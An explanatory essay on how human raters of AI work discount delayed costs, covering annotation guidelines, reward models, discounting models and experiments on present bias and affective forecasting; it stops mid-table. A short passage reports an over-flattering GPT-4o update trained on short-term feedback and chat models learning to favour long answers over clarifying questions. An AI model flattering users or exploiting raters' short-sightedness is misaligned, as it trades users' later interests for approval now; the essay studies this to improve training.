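# Present bias and delayed costs in human ratings of AI work

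## What a rating at delivery records, and how discounting is described

Present bias is the tendency to give extra weight to what happens now compared with what happens later. Economists and psychologists have studied it mainly in choices about money, food and effort. It also bears on how companies train AI systems, because that training relies partly on people's judgments of AI work, which they usually make as soon as they receive it. Some problems appear only later. Code that runs well today may break once the database grows, and a contract clause that reads smoothly may cause a dispute months after signing.

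A *rater* is anyone whose judgment of an AI output is recorded, whether a paid annotator or a user giving feedback on their own task. A *delivery-time rating* is one the rater gives on receiving the output, before anyone knows its consequences. A *hindsight rating* of the same output comes from someone who has seen those consequences, real or simulated. A *delayed cost* is a cost of the output that falls weeks or months after delivery. The open questions are how strongly raters discount such costs, why they do so, and whether models trained on their ratings learn to do the same.

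### Who rates, and what they have to answer

Lambert, Gilbert and Zick write in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) that developers built the first reward models for chatbots on comparisons by large numbers of crowdworkers. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) that professional workforces now produce the data behind the most popular models, and that little of that data is open to inspection.

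One exception is *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) from the chip maker NVIDIA, which released 40,476 rated pairs of answers with the full instructions to annotators. Two data vendors, Scale AI and Translated, recruited more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. Annotators of code needed work experience in software engineering, and annotators of science questions needed a relevant degree.

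Each annotator reads a conversation and two answers to its last message. They score each answer from 1 to 5 on correctness, clarity, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness. Then they pick the better one, say whether it is slightly better, better or much better, and give a reason in 10 to 50 words. They may search the web but not use a language model. For code, they also check that the snippet has enough comments and follows an established style.

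None of those scales covers what happens after someone uses the answer. An annotator who suspects that a piece of code will fail in two months could reflect that in the overall helpfulness rating, which covers any relevant quality the other scales miss, but nothing prompts annotators to look for such problems. The closest the instructions come to considering later effects is a remark that the conversation may continue, so a clarifying question is sometimes the best answer. The instructions also require annotators to skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, which excludes much of the work where delayed costs could be largest. When Wang and colleagues searched the annotators' written reasons for keywords, about half mentioned correctness, about half clarity, and just under a third length. Their list had no category for later effects, so the count doesn't show how often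 annotators considered them.

Agreement between annotators was high, at 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This suggests that they were not careless, but it is very weak evidence that they considered delayed costs, because people who all overlook the same future repair will still agree. The data cleaning may have made the problem worse. Three to five people judged each pair, and the researchers kept the three judgments closest to one another. If four annotators liked a quick fix and a fifth foresaw the trouble it would cause, the researchers would have dropped the fifth judgment.

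Experts are recruited in a separate market, above the general pool of raters. Recruiters advertise $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), and bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes coders, investment bankers and journalists who take such work through brokers like Mercor and Surge. These experts do more than choose between answers. In Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, Foody, of Mercor, compares a poet on the platform to an English professor who draws up a rubric, a list of criteria for grading. Rubrics are a promising way to account for delayed costs, because a senior engineer can write "will this be hard to maintain?" into one once and have it apply to thousands of answers, although a rubric covers only what its author thought of.

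Instructions also differ in whose preferences annotators are told to apply. *HelpSteer3-Preference* gives annotators a shared standard. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 3,603 annotators in five countries, paid $28 to $90 an hour, labelled answers according to their own opinions. A rating under a shared standard is partly a judgment about what somebody else would want, which matters for explaining why ratings leave out later costs.

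Users, by contrast, rate answers to their own questions and often live with the results. They usually rate with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving a chat product already in public use, includes a small study of when people press it. Users often ignored early clarifying questions and reacted to the final, concrete answer, and they typically pressed thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, while saying thanks and goodbye. Models trained to predict thumbs-up therefore favoured long answers over clarifying questions. A clarifying question takes the user a minute now and may spare them a wrong answer later, so this is a small example of a rating signal that underweights later outcomes. The developers ended up using these models only as an extra score for ranking candidate answers, not for direct training.

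Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, note that asking users for feedback can be disruptive. They looked for feedback in conversation logs instead, in remarks such as requests for clarification. Adding the content of those remarks to training helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. This kind of feedback also captures only the problems a user notices before the conversation ends. A user who discovers a problem two months later rarely returns to the chat to report it.

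Commercial schedules also make it hard for ratings to capture delayed costs. Lambert describes a typical smaller contract for preference data, worth around $500,000, as six weeks of weekly batches, with the buyer hoping to see a better model by week four or five. A cost that surfaced eight weeks after delivery would appear after the contract had ended, even for answers in the first batch. Developers also want comparisons between answers from their current family of models, and data that they cannot use promptly goes stale. Annotators move on quickly too. A screenwriter whose account appeared in Longreads (2026) took up and lost seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026.

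### How the answers become a reward model

*Preference data* are records of which of two outputs a rater preferred, or of approval and disapproval, that developers use for training. To turn these records into a form a computer can optimise, developers usually use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of contests. It assigns every answer a hidden score and assumes that the chance of a rater choosing one answer over another depends only on the gap between their scores. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen; a gap of one point gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of two points 88%. A *reward model* is a language model that developers have altered to read a request and an answer and output a single number, the estimated score. Developers train it on pairs of answers labelled with the rater's choice, adjusting it until the chosen answers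 tend to get the higher scores. Lambert notes that many projects discard the strength of the preference at this point, so hesitant and emphatic choices can count the same.

The reward model then takes the raters' place. It scores the chatbot's answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Human preference is only part of what shapes a current model, because training also uses other signals, such as automatic checks of mathematics and code. But where preference is the target, the reward model learns only from the text and the raters' choices, so a delayed cost can affect the score only if it affected a choice. OpenAI has shown some awareness of this problem. After withdrawing an over-flattering version of GPT-4o, it wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.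 A companion post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the withdrawn update had introduced thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a further reward signal.

### Three ways to discount the future

Discounting an outcome means valuing it less because it is in the future. Cheung (2024), in *Time Preference*, distinguishes three models of how people do this. Each assigns a weight to an outcome that occurs after a delay t.

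*Exponential discounting* multiplies the value of an outcome t periods away by δ^t, so each period of delay reduces the remaining value by the same proportion. The discount factor δ is the share of value kept per period. With δ = 0.95 per year, an hour of work counts as 0.95 hours if it is a year away and about 0.90 hours if it is two years away.

*Hyperbolic discounting* multiplies an outcome's value by 1/(1 + kt), where t is the delay and k sets the steepness. With k = 1 a year, an outcome is worth half its full value after one year, a third after two and a quarter after three, so each year removes a smaller proportion of the remaining value than the year before. Psychologists tend to use this form.

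Behavioural economists favour *quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, which gives immediate outcomes their full weight of 1 and weights outcomes at any later time t by βδ^t. The new term β measures present bias. It marks down every later outcome once, by the same proportion, whether the outcome is a week or ten years away. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019) expresses a person's total valuation as the value of today's outcome plus β times the sum of all later outcomes, each weighted by its own δ^t. Setting β = 1 gives exponential discounting, and a lower β means a stronger bias.

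(Reinforcement learning has a discount factor as well, usually written γ, which sets how much later rewards count inside the training algorithm. Lambert notes that language-model training often leaves it at 1. It is a setting that engineers choose and has no connection with how raters see the future.)

Someone who discounts at a constant rate with a low δ is impatient, but their ranking of two options does not change merely because time passes, so constant discounting is not an error in itself. Cheung concludes that these differences in patience predict that some people will make more short-sighted choices in general, but not that anyone will give in to temptation against their own earlier plan. Bias in the strict sense is inconsistency between what a person chooses in advance and what they choose on the spot.

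### A code change with a late repair

Suppose an AI coding assistant offers a developer two versions of a change to a program. Change A saves 2.5 hours of work today but has a 50% chance of causing 6 hours of repair in eight weeks, an expected 3 hours. Change B does neither. On average, A adds half an hour of work, so a developer who weighed all hours equally would choose B.

This example uses a β of 0.75 and a δ of 0.95 a year for the developer. The figures are illustrative, since measured values of β vary a good deal between studies. Eight weeks are 8/52 of a year, so δ barely reduces the delayed cost, from 3 hours to 3 × 0.95^(8/52) = 2.98 hours. Present bias reduces it much more, to 0.75 × 2.98 = 2.23 hours. The 2.5-hour saving is immediate, so it isn't discounted. At delivery, A therefore seems better by about a quarter of an hour, and a rating made then records a preference for A.

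If the same developer is asked a month earlier which version they would like to receive next month, the saving is a month away and the repair almost three months away, so β discounts both. The saving counts as 1.87 hours and the repair as 2.22, so the developer prefers B. The code and the developer's knowledge of it are the same for both answers. This is the preference reversal that Imai and colleagues use to define present bias, except that here the larger, later item is a cost.

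Impatience without present bias could also produce a vote for A, but only if it were extreme. An exponential discounter would need a δ below about 0.31 a year, which means treating an hour a year from now as worth less than twenty minutes today. The table compares four developers who face the same two changes.

| Developer's discounting | The 3 expected hours count at delivery as | Choice at delivery | Choice one month ahead | Choice two months ahead |
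|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.95 a year | 2.98 hours | B | B | B |
| Exponential, δ = 0.25 a year | 2.42 hours | A | A | A |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.03 a week | 2.42 hours | A | A | B |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.75, δ = 0.95 a year | 2.23 hours | A | B | B |

The very impatient exponential developer and the hyperbolic one assign the repair the same value at delivery, to two decimal places, so no one could distinguish them by their delivery-time ratings. The only way to distinguish them is to ask in advance which option they would choose. The question has to come early enough, because the hyperbolic developer switches to B only when the choice is nearly seven weeks or more away.

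Experimenters ask that question in two ways. The easier way, which Cheung describes as typical, is to offer a person both choices in a single session, one with an immediate option and one with everything shifted into the future, and infer a reversal from the difference. The more direct way is a longitudinal design, in which they offer the original choice again on the later date, though this is harder to organise and some participants drop out. For AI work, a longitudinal design would mean asking a team which version it wants at the planning stage and again on the day the code arrives. Ordinary preference data contain only the second answer. Fitting a reward model to them assumes that preference depends only on the request and the response, but a rater with β below 1 ranks A and B differently depending on the date.

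The arithmetic also assumes that six hours of repair are exactly six times as bad as one. Imai and colleagues report that studies in which participants trade off tedious work usually assume each additional hour is worse than the last. On that assumption, six hours of repair could be more than six times as bad as one, and a rater would have to discount the repair somewhat more strongly to vote for A.

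### Four reasons why a later cost may count for little

A vote for A does not establish present bias, because the repair may count for less not only when it is delayed but also when it is uncertain, the rater did not foresee it, or it falls on someone else. The *total weight*, w, is the fraction of a delayed cost that counts in a rating, whatever the reason. In the example, w is 2.23 divided by 3, or 0.74. Any rater whose w is below 0.83 will choose A at delivery.

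β and δ describe discounting for delay. Discounting for uncertainty is harder to judge because some of it is correct. Counting a 50% chance of six hours as three hours is good arithmetic, and w measures only how far a rater's count falls below those three. But a rater may go further and ignore repair work entirely because it might never be needed. Researchers who study time preference have long had to deal with uncertainty too. Cheung warns that if participants trust an immediate payment more than a later one, their caution will look like impatience, and the experimenter will overstate present bias. Researchers therefore hand out business cards in case a payment fails to arrive, and split the participation fee so that both dates involve the same trouble. Imai and colleagues think that such precautions have mostly worked. Nobody takes comparable precautions with ratings of AI work, where raters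 can see the saving on the screen but have to guess at the repair.

Raters may also fail to foresee costs. Someone who reads change A and puts the chance of repair at 10% expects 0.6 hours of it. Their w is 0.2 even though they don't discount at all, and asking them a month ahead would not help, because they would make the same wrong estimate then. A specialist may spot a fragile dependency that a generalist misses, and an annotator with a queue of tasks and little time for each may spot nothing.

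Last, the person rating the work may not be the one who has to deal with its later problems. The prompts in *HelpSteer3-Preference* came from collections of real people's conversations with chatbots, so the annotators were judging answers to strangers' requests and would never have to repair the code themselves. How much weight they gave to a stranger's lost time depended on the instructions, their own conscientiousness, and how vividly they pictured that person. Users may also avoid the consequences of their choices, since a developer who accepts change A today may have left the team by the time it breaks.

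These reasons can combine. A rater who thinks the repair is half as likely as it really is, and who also discounts with β = 0.75 and δ = 0.95, weights the 3 expected hours by 0.37, counting them as 1.1 hours. Another rater may forecast the repair accurately and not discount at all, but give the code owner's time about 37% of the weight they give their own time. Both raters would enter the same rating, but better forecasts would help only the first rater.

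Three explanations of the shortfall follow from this. On the present-bias view, raters foresee the repair and care about it, but give it less weight because it comes later. On the misprediction view, raters would give later costs nearly full weight if they foresaw them, but they misjudge how likely or how bad those costs will be. On the third view, raters judge on behalf of someone else, and a later cost counts only as far as they picture that person's future and give it weight.

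## The first view: raters are present-biased

Economic research on saving popularized the quasi-hyperbolic weights in the code example. In *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), Laibson used them to model people who plan to start saving hard next year but want to put it off again when next year arrives. Laibson assumed that these people expect to procrastinate, so they lock money away in assets that are slow to sell. At the end of 1994, more than two-thirds of American households' $28.5 trillion in domestic assets was illiquid, including pensions and homes, although Laibson accepted that people also hold such assets for other reasons, such as high returns.

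O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, review twenty years of work with the model. They stress that the bias depends on when a person feels enjoyment or effort, not on when money changes hands. Since it favours only the present, it can affect a rating only if the rater gains or suffers something at about the time they give it.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, name hyperbolic discounting among the biases that may affect the human feedback used to train AI models. They suggest that annotators often reason short-sightedly and may neglect long-term or cumulative effects, but they did not measure any rater's discounting. They simulated biased raters by marking the biased answer as preferred, usually in three pairs out of four, to test a method that gives suspect labels less influence. The evidence for present bias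 in ratings therefore comes mostly from experiments on other kinds of work.

### Two channels

*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) separates activities with immediate rewards, such as seeing a film, from activities with immediate costs, such as writing a report. Present bias leads people to do pleasant things too soon and unpleasant things too late. Rating AI work can involve both immediate rewards and immediate costs.

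In the *own-use channel*, a user rates work done on their own task, as the developer does with change A. The developer enjoys the finished feature and the free time immediately, and β reduces the weight they give to the later repair.

In the *checking channel*, the effort of rating well is immediate and the benefit comes later. Suppose checking a piece of code properly takes an annotator ten tedious minutes, and they think the later benefit is worth twelve minutes of their effort. The benefit might be a place on the next project, or less trouble for whoever uses the code. A week ahead, the effort and the benefit are both in the future, so β reduces them equally and the annotator plans to check. Once the code is on the screen, the ten minutes count in full but the benefit counts as only 0.75 × 12 = 9 minutes, so they skip the check.

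With the same β, present bias can distort ratings more by leading annotators to skip checks than by leading them to discount a repair they know about. A user who knows about the repair still gives it about three-quarters of its weight, whereas an annotator who skips the check may never learn of it and so give it no weight. To an observer, this looks like poor foresight, but the annotator meant to check and could have found the problem.

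### Planned work and work on the day

The laboratory experiment most similar to the checking channel is in *Working Over Time*, a 2013 working paper by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger that became a journal article in 2015. They recruited 102 people at Berkeley for seven weeks of dull screen work. The two jobs were transcribing rows of blurry Greek letters and completing rows in Tetris, and each task took a little under a minute. Anyone who finished everything got $100 in week seven, however they had spread the work, so participants chose only when to do it.

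In week 1, participants divided tasks between weeks 2 and 3 at five exchange rates. Depending on the rate, each task done in week 2 spared them between half a task and one and a half tasks in week 3. In week 2 they made the same choices again without seeing their earlier answers, but the week 2 tasks were now due that day. They then had to carry out one of their choices, picked at random with a 90% chance that it was one made in week 2. Before choosing each time, everyone had to do ten tasks of each job, so they knew how tiresome the work was.

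Augenblick and colleagues analysed the choices of 80 participants. In week 1, participants planned to do an average of 26.59 tasks in week 2. When week 2 came, they chose 24.12, about 9% fewer. The estimate of β was 0.888, and apart from this present bias, a week's delay made almost no difference. β was below 0.99 for 56% of participants, while 29% showed the opposite bias and took on more work than planned once it was due.

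The same people also divided cash payments between dates, and their β for money was between 0.97 and 0.99. A person's present bias over money was almost unrelated to their present bias over work. This suggests that the effort of checking matters more to annotators than when they are paid, and that a questionnaire about money would be a poor way to identify present-biased annotators.

Participants might have cut back for reasons other than present bias, such as a busier day or harder tasks than they expected. To address this, Augenblick and colleagues offered them a commitment in week 4 that made the early plan count with 90% probability instead of 10%. When it was free, 59% took it, and these people had shown more bias in the first weeks (a β of 0.835, against 0.965 for the rest). Someone who only expected to learn more about their schedule should have preferred to stay flexible. But demand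 was weak, since 91% turned the commitment down when it cost 25 cents.

In this experiment, participants who put off a task had to do it, or some multiple of it, a week later, whereas an annotator who skips a check usually never has to do it. *Estimating present bias and sophistication over effort and money* (Cerrone, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) is closer to annotation, because its participants could simply do less. The researchers recruited people through the online platform Prolific and asked how many transcription tasks they wanted to do on each of three consecutive days, at 1 to 9 pence a task, with all pay arriving on the third day. Participants chose 14% fewer tasks for the same day than for a future day. The estimates of β for effort ranged from 0.70 to 0.79, depending on the specification, and those for money were close to 1. These figures come from 80 of the 108 people with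 complete data, after the researchers removed those whose answers never varied and those whose choices were least consistent.

Such experiments may understate the bias. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, and compared choices made two days ahead with choices made when the work was imminent. The bias was far greater when the choice was certain to take effect. In the Berkeley experiment, each choice made on the day had only a 9% chance of taking effect. An annotator's decision to check an answer takes effect immediately and with certainty.

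Even so, in the own-use channel, these values of β change the choice only when the time saved now and the time lost later are fairly close. With a β of 0.888, the developer would count the 3 expected hours of repair as 2.64, more than the 2.5 hours saved, and would correctly choose change B. With a β of 0.79, they would count them as 2.35 and choose A. Nobody with a β of 0.70 would knowingly accept a quick fix whose later cost was twice what it saved. If raters approve of work with much larger delayed costs than that, they probably either don't know about the costs or don't care who bears them.

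### People who do not foresee their own bias

Economists call a present-biased person *sophisticated* if they know they will be just as biased in the future, and *naive* if they expect to be patient from tomorrow on. O'Donoghue and Rabin illustrate the difference with someone who has to write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and will miss the film shown that day. The films get better each week and are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13. A patient person writes the report on the first Saturday and misses the worst film.

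With a β of one half, a naive person compares losing 3 today with losing 5 next week, which feels like 2.5, and waits. They make similar comparisons on the next two Saturdays, wait each time, and miss the best film. A sophisticated person also waits one week, but then writes the report because they foresee that they would otherwise put it off until the last Saturday. Annotators who can reorder their queue could make the naive person's mistake by leaving the longest piece of code for later in the week, sure that they will read it carefully then, and rushing it on the last evening.

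In the own-use channel, naivety makes no difference to a single choice with fixed consequences, because the user needs to know only what they want now. Naivety matters if accepting the work leaves them with something to do. Suppose the developer could prevent change A's repair by spending 2.6 hours tidying the code in any week before it breaks. This is worth doing, because the expected repair time is 3 hours. With β at 0.75, tidying next week feels like only 1.95 hours of work, so the developer plans to do it then, and next week they postpone it again. In the final week, tidying takes the full 2.6 hours and the expected repair feels like 2.25, so they don't tidy.

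At delivery, the naive developer counts the extra work A will cause later as 1.95 hours, because they believe they will tidy up. A sophisticated developer with the same β knows they won't and counts it as 2.23 hours. If A saved 2 hours instead of 2.5, only the naive developer would still vote for it.

Self-knowledge can also make things worse when the reward is immediate. O'Donoghue and Rabin also consider a person with a coupon for just one of the four films. A patient person waits for the best film, and a naive one gives in on the third Saturday. A sophisticated person goes to the first film because they expect to give in later anyway. A user choosing between a rough draft now and several rounds of revision could reason the same way and approve the first draft. So naivety reliably makes things worse where checking is the immediate cost, but whether it does so in the own-use channel depends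 on the choices that follow.

Most people seem to fall between the two types. Cerrone and colleagues asked participants to predict their own choices. The predictions implied a 10% drop in same-day work, compared with an actual drop of 14%, though the difference was not statistically significant in the simplest comparison. About three-quarters of participants predicted the direction of their bias correctly. Cerrone and colleagues also cite Fedyk (2024), who found that people foresee other people's present bias better than their own. A project manager may therefore expect shortcuts that the annotators don't expect to take.

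### What the view predicts

If present bias explains the shortfall, the weight users give to a stated cost should drop sharply between "today" and "next week" and hardly at all after that. The table shows the weight three of the developers from the earlier example would give to a cost they knew was certain.

| Developer's discounting | Cost today | In one week | In eight weeks | In one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
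| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 0.75, δ = 0.95 a year | 1 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Hyperbolic, k = 0.03 a week | 1 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| Exponential, δ = 0.25 a year | 1 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

Even a modest drop in the first week would be informative because, as O'Donoghue and Rabin point out, a rater with a constant discount rate would have to be extremely impatient to produce it. A rater who discounted a cost that was sure to occur by 10% for one week's delay, and kept discounting at that rate, would give a cost a year away less than half a percent of its weight. O'Donoghue and Rabin also admit that little evidence directly compares the quasi-hyperbolic curve with the hyperbolic one. A gradual decline in ratings would count against a bias towards the present moment, but it would not rule out hyperbolic discounting.

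If raters are present-biased, the ratings they promise in advance should also be stricter than the ratings they give on the spot, as in the developer's switch between B and A. Annotators should also plan more checks than they carry out. Comparing planned checks with completed ones helps to distinguish present bias from indifference, because someone who sees no value in checking would not plan to do it.

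### An annotator consumes nothing from the output

A serious objection to applying any of this to paid annotators is that they don't get the finished feature or the free afternoon. When an annotator compares changes A and B, it is a stranger who saves hours today and who spends hours on repairs in two months. O'Donoghue and Rabin note that a present-biased person behaves just like a time-consistent one when neither the reward nor the cost of an activity is immediate. On their model, β should not affect how an annotator weighs the stranger's hours against each other.

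The annotator still has to make the effort of checking, though, and that effort is immediate, so present bias can still affect paid ratings. It can explain why annotators miss a later cost, but not why they would discount one they have already read about. If an answer comes with a reliable note that the code will need six hours of repair in eight weeks, the annotator has nothing left to check, and should weigh those hours almost as heavily as the hours the stranger saves today. A user rating their own task would still discount the repair hours. If paid annotators discount stated costs as steeply as users do, something other than present bias must be the reason.

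## The second view: raters mispredict what will follow

A person who rates code on the day it arrives has to predict what will happen to it later and how much that will matter. On the misprediction view, raters care about hours spent later almost as much as hours spent now, but they get at least one of those predictions wrong. Psychologists have mostly studied how well people predict what a future event will feel like, which they call *affective forecasting*.

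### Football fans on the day after a game

Daniel Gilbert, Timothy Wilson and their colleagues found that people often expect an event to affect their happiness more strongly, or for longer, than it does. Psychologists call this the *impact bias*. In one study, assistant professors predicted that their tenure decision would affect their happiness for several years, but former assistant professors who had won tenure were no happier than those who had not.

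Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues (1998), in *Immune Neglect*, argued that people have mental defences that soften bad experiences, but are mostly unaware of these defences and so leave them out of their forecasts. This explains why people overestimate future misery, but not why they overestimate future joy. Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues (2000), in *Focalism*, proposed that both errors also arise because people picture the event by itself and forget what else will be going on at the time.

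To test this, Wilson and colleagues recruited 27 football fans at the University of Virginia about two months before a game in November 1996. A randomly chosen group first filled in a "diary" for the Monday after the game. They estimated how many hours they would spend on ten ordinary activities, such as classes, meals and seeing friends, and then wrote down what they expected to be doing in each hour of the day. All the fans then predicted their general happiness, on a nine-point scale, for the day of the game and the three days after it, once assuming a win and once assuming a loss. The day after Virginia won the game, the fans rated their happiness in response to a question that did not mention football.

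Fans who had not filled in the diary predicted they would be 1.43 points happier than usual, but reported being 0.14 points less happy. Those who had filled it in predicted a rise of only 0.08 and reported a fall of 0.54. The diary cut the error from about 1.6 points to 0.6, although with so few people the difference between the two errors was only marginally significant. In a larger study, only 3 of the 283 thoughts that fans listed on the Mondays and Tuesdays after games were about the weekend's football, which supports the explanation.

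The impact bias is an odd starting point for explaining why raters neglect later costs, because it would lead them to give those costs too much weight. Just as fans overestimate how gloomy they will feel after a defeat, a developer might overestimate how miserable it will be to repair change A. That developer would rate A too harshly, with a total weight w above 1.

Focalism depends on what the person is thinking about, so it can have the opposite effect at delivery. When the code arrives, the developer is thinking about the finished feature and the free afternoon. They may give no thought to the repair in eight weeks, just as professors imagining tenure forget the committee meetings and the dead car battery, and they may overestimate how pleased the feature will make them. This is an extrapolation, since nobody in these experiments rated AI work. It implies that w could jump from near 0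 to above 1 as soon as somebody mentions the repair.

The Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) lists a forecasting error called *future anhedonia*, the belief that feelings will be less intense in the future than they are now. LibreTexts' *Predicting Present and Future Affect* describes six experiments on this error, in which researchers asked people how happy they would be to receive $20, or a $25 coffee-shop gift card, now and at a later date. These rewards were small and pleasant, so we can only guess whether the same error applies to six hours of debugging. If it does, a developer would discount the repair even after reading about it, because they would expect to mind the work less in the future than they would now.

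### Whether the impact bias is an artifact

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argued that the wording of researchers' questions had inflated the impact bias. In a typical study, people imagine an event and predict how happy they will be "in general". Later they report how happy they are in general, without being reminded of the event. Levine and colleagues suspected that people took the first question to be about the event itself, which would mean that researchers were comparing answers to two different questions.

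Three weeks before the 2008 American presidential election, researchers asked students how happy they would be a few days after the vote if Barack Obama won. In the days after Obama's victory, they asked some of the students how happy they felt in general and the others how happy they felt about the result. Supporters of both candidates had predicted more extreme feelings than the general question showed. But John McCain's supporters had accurately predicted their feelings about the result, and Obama's supporters were slightly happier about it than they had predicted. The correlation between prediction and experience was 0.89 for feelings about the result and 0.30 for general happiness. In a separate study, between 75% and 81% of students who answered the general question said they had taken it to mean the election outcome. The bias toward extreme predictions also shrank in a study of exam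 grades when the researchers made the question clearer.

Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, replied that Levine and colleagues had left contrary studies out of their meta-analysis, misclassified studies, merged conditions that were meant to have opposite effects, and miscoded some results. They added that the new experiments were open to other explanations.

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013) replied in *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*. They removed the studies whose inclusion Wilson and Gilbert had questioned and still found that people predicted their feelings about an event better than their later general mood. They also ran a new experiment with a newspaper article about a child's death. People who had read only a summary predicted how bad they would feel after reading the whole article, averaging 4.92 on a nine-point scale.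 Readers of the full article reported an average of 4.33 if asked immediately, 3.41 if they first answered neutral questions about it, and 2.93 if they first watched a bland two-minute video. Levine and colleagues concluded that people overestimate an event's effect on their general mood but can predict fairly well how they will feel while thinking about it.

The dispute is heated, but it matters less for delayed costs. A developer who pictures the repair should predict its unpleasantness about correctly if Levine and colleagues are right, and overestimate it if Wilson and Gilbert are right. Levine and colleagues accept that people sometimes underestimate their feelings about an event, but neither side thinks this is the usual error. The misprediction view therefore holds only if raters don't picture the repair at all, or have a picture of it that is distorted in some other way.

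### Projecting today's state onto the future

Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003), in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, describe one such distortion. People know that their tastes will change, and in which direction, but they underestimate by how much. In the simplest version of the model, a person's forecast is a blend:

predicted value = (1 − q) × true future value + q × value in today's state

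With q at 0 the forecast is correct, and with q at 1 the person assumes they will always feel as they do now.

The clearest evidence they cite is an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen (1998). Office workers chose a snack to receive a week later. The healthy options were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones included crisps and chocolate bars. The researchers asked them either just after lunch, when they were full, or late in the afternoon, when they were hungry, and told them the snack would come at one of those two times. The table shows how many chose an unhealthy snack.

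| State when choosing | Snack arrives when hungry | Snack arrives when full |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Full | 56% | 26% |

If the workers had predicted their tastes correctly, the two rows would match. Hungry workers chose fewer unhealthy snacks for a time when they would be full, but 42% still chose one, compared with 26% of those who were already full. They made about two-thirds of the adjustment needed. People get hungry every day, so inexperience can't explain the mistake.

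A developer who accepts code on a quiet afternoon could make the same mistake about time. Suppose an hour of repair will be twice as painful in eight weeks, just before a product launch, as it would be today. With q at 0.4, the developer predicts 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 times today's pain instead of 2, so w is 0.8. On a frantic day with a quiet month ahead, the same bias would make them overestimate how painful later repairs will be. Projection bias therefore adds error to ratings, but not always in the same direction.

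Misprediction can still favour quick fixes over time. Loewenstein and colleagues show that a shopper with a single chance to buy something is as likely to miss a good purchase as to make a bad one. But a shopper who can buy on any day, and cannot easily return the goods, will buy too much, because one day of unusual enthusiasm is enough to lead to a purchase. A developer whose assistant offers shortcuts every day is in a similar position, because one day in the wrong mood is enough to accept a shortcut, and code is hard to remove after colleagues have built on it.

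Loewenstein and colleagues also give a reason not to rely too much on the football diary. Healthy people rate life on dialysis at 0.39 on a scale from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (perfect health), while patients rate it at 0.56. If focalism caused the gap, thinking about the rest of a patient's life should narrow it. When Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson tried several such exercises, healthy people's estimates fell further. Getting people to think about how they adapt to illness sometimes worked better. Telling raters to think more broadly may not improve their forecasts unless the instruction directs them to what they have missed.

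### How a patient person can appear to discount

The savers in Laibson's 1997 model were present-biased. Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, later showed that perfectly patient people can behave similarly. They value an hour next year exactly as much as an hour today, but they cannot predict next year accurately. The derivation has four steps when applied to the later costs of a code change.

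1. The developer knows roughly what changes of this kind cost later. The costs average μ hours and vary around that average with variance V.
2. The developer imagines the future of this particular change and arrives at an estimate s, which is the true cost u plus a random error. The estimate is correct on average, but the variance of the error grows with the delay and equals vt for a cost t weeks away.
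3. The best forecast combines s and μ, weighting each by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. The weight on s is (1/vt) ÷ (1/vt + 1/V). This simplifies to 1/(1 + αt), where α = v/V.
4. The random errors cancel out across many developers, so the average forecast is μ + (u − μ)/(1 + αt).

If μ is zero, the average forecast is u/(1 + αt), which is hyperbolic discounting with α in place of k. If α is 0.03 a week, the 3 expected hours of repair count as 2.42 at delivery, the same figure as for the hyperbolic developer in the earlier example, who voted for change A. This developer is perfectly patient and has reasoned correctly from poor information, but also votes for A.

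When μ is not zero, forecasts shrink towards the usual cost instead of towards zero. Gabaix and Laibson illustrate this with a driver who sees a pothole ahead. Hitting it will cost 4 units and swerving costs 2. Most potholes are minor, with an average cost of 1, and the driver is still so far away that their own estimate gets a weight of only one-tenth. On average, drivers forecast 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3, which is less than the cost of swerving, so they keep going and hit it. A rater who has seen many harmless code changes is in the same position when judging a dangerous one.

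The average time lost later cancels out when a rater compares two answers of the same kind. Suppose code changes need an average of one hour of later repairs. With α at 0.03, developers forecast 2.61 hours for change A, whose true expected repair time is 3 hours, and 0.19 hours for change B, which will need no repairs. The difference is again 2.42 hours. So preference data from patient raters would show hyperbolic weights whatever the average repair time is. A single thumbs-up or thumbs-down is harder to interpret, because the developer's forecast for the harmless change includes about twelve minutes of repairs that it will never need.

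The hyperbolic curve depends on the error variance growing in proportion to the delay. The table covers other assumptions, giving the error variance as a multiple of V and then the weight that a difference in later costs would receive.

| How the error variance grows | Multiple of V at one week, eight weeks, one year | Weight at one week, eight weeks, one year | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
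| In proportion to the delay | 0.03, 0.24, 1.56 | 0.97, 0.81, 0.39 | Hyperbolic, k = 0.03 a week |
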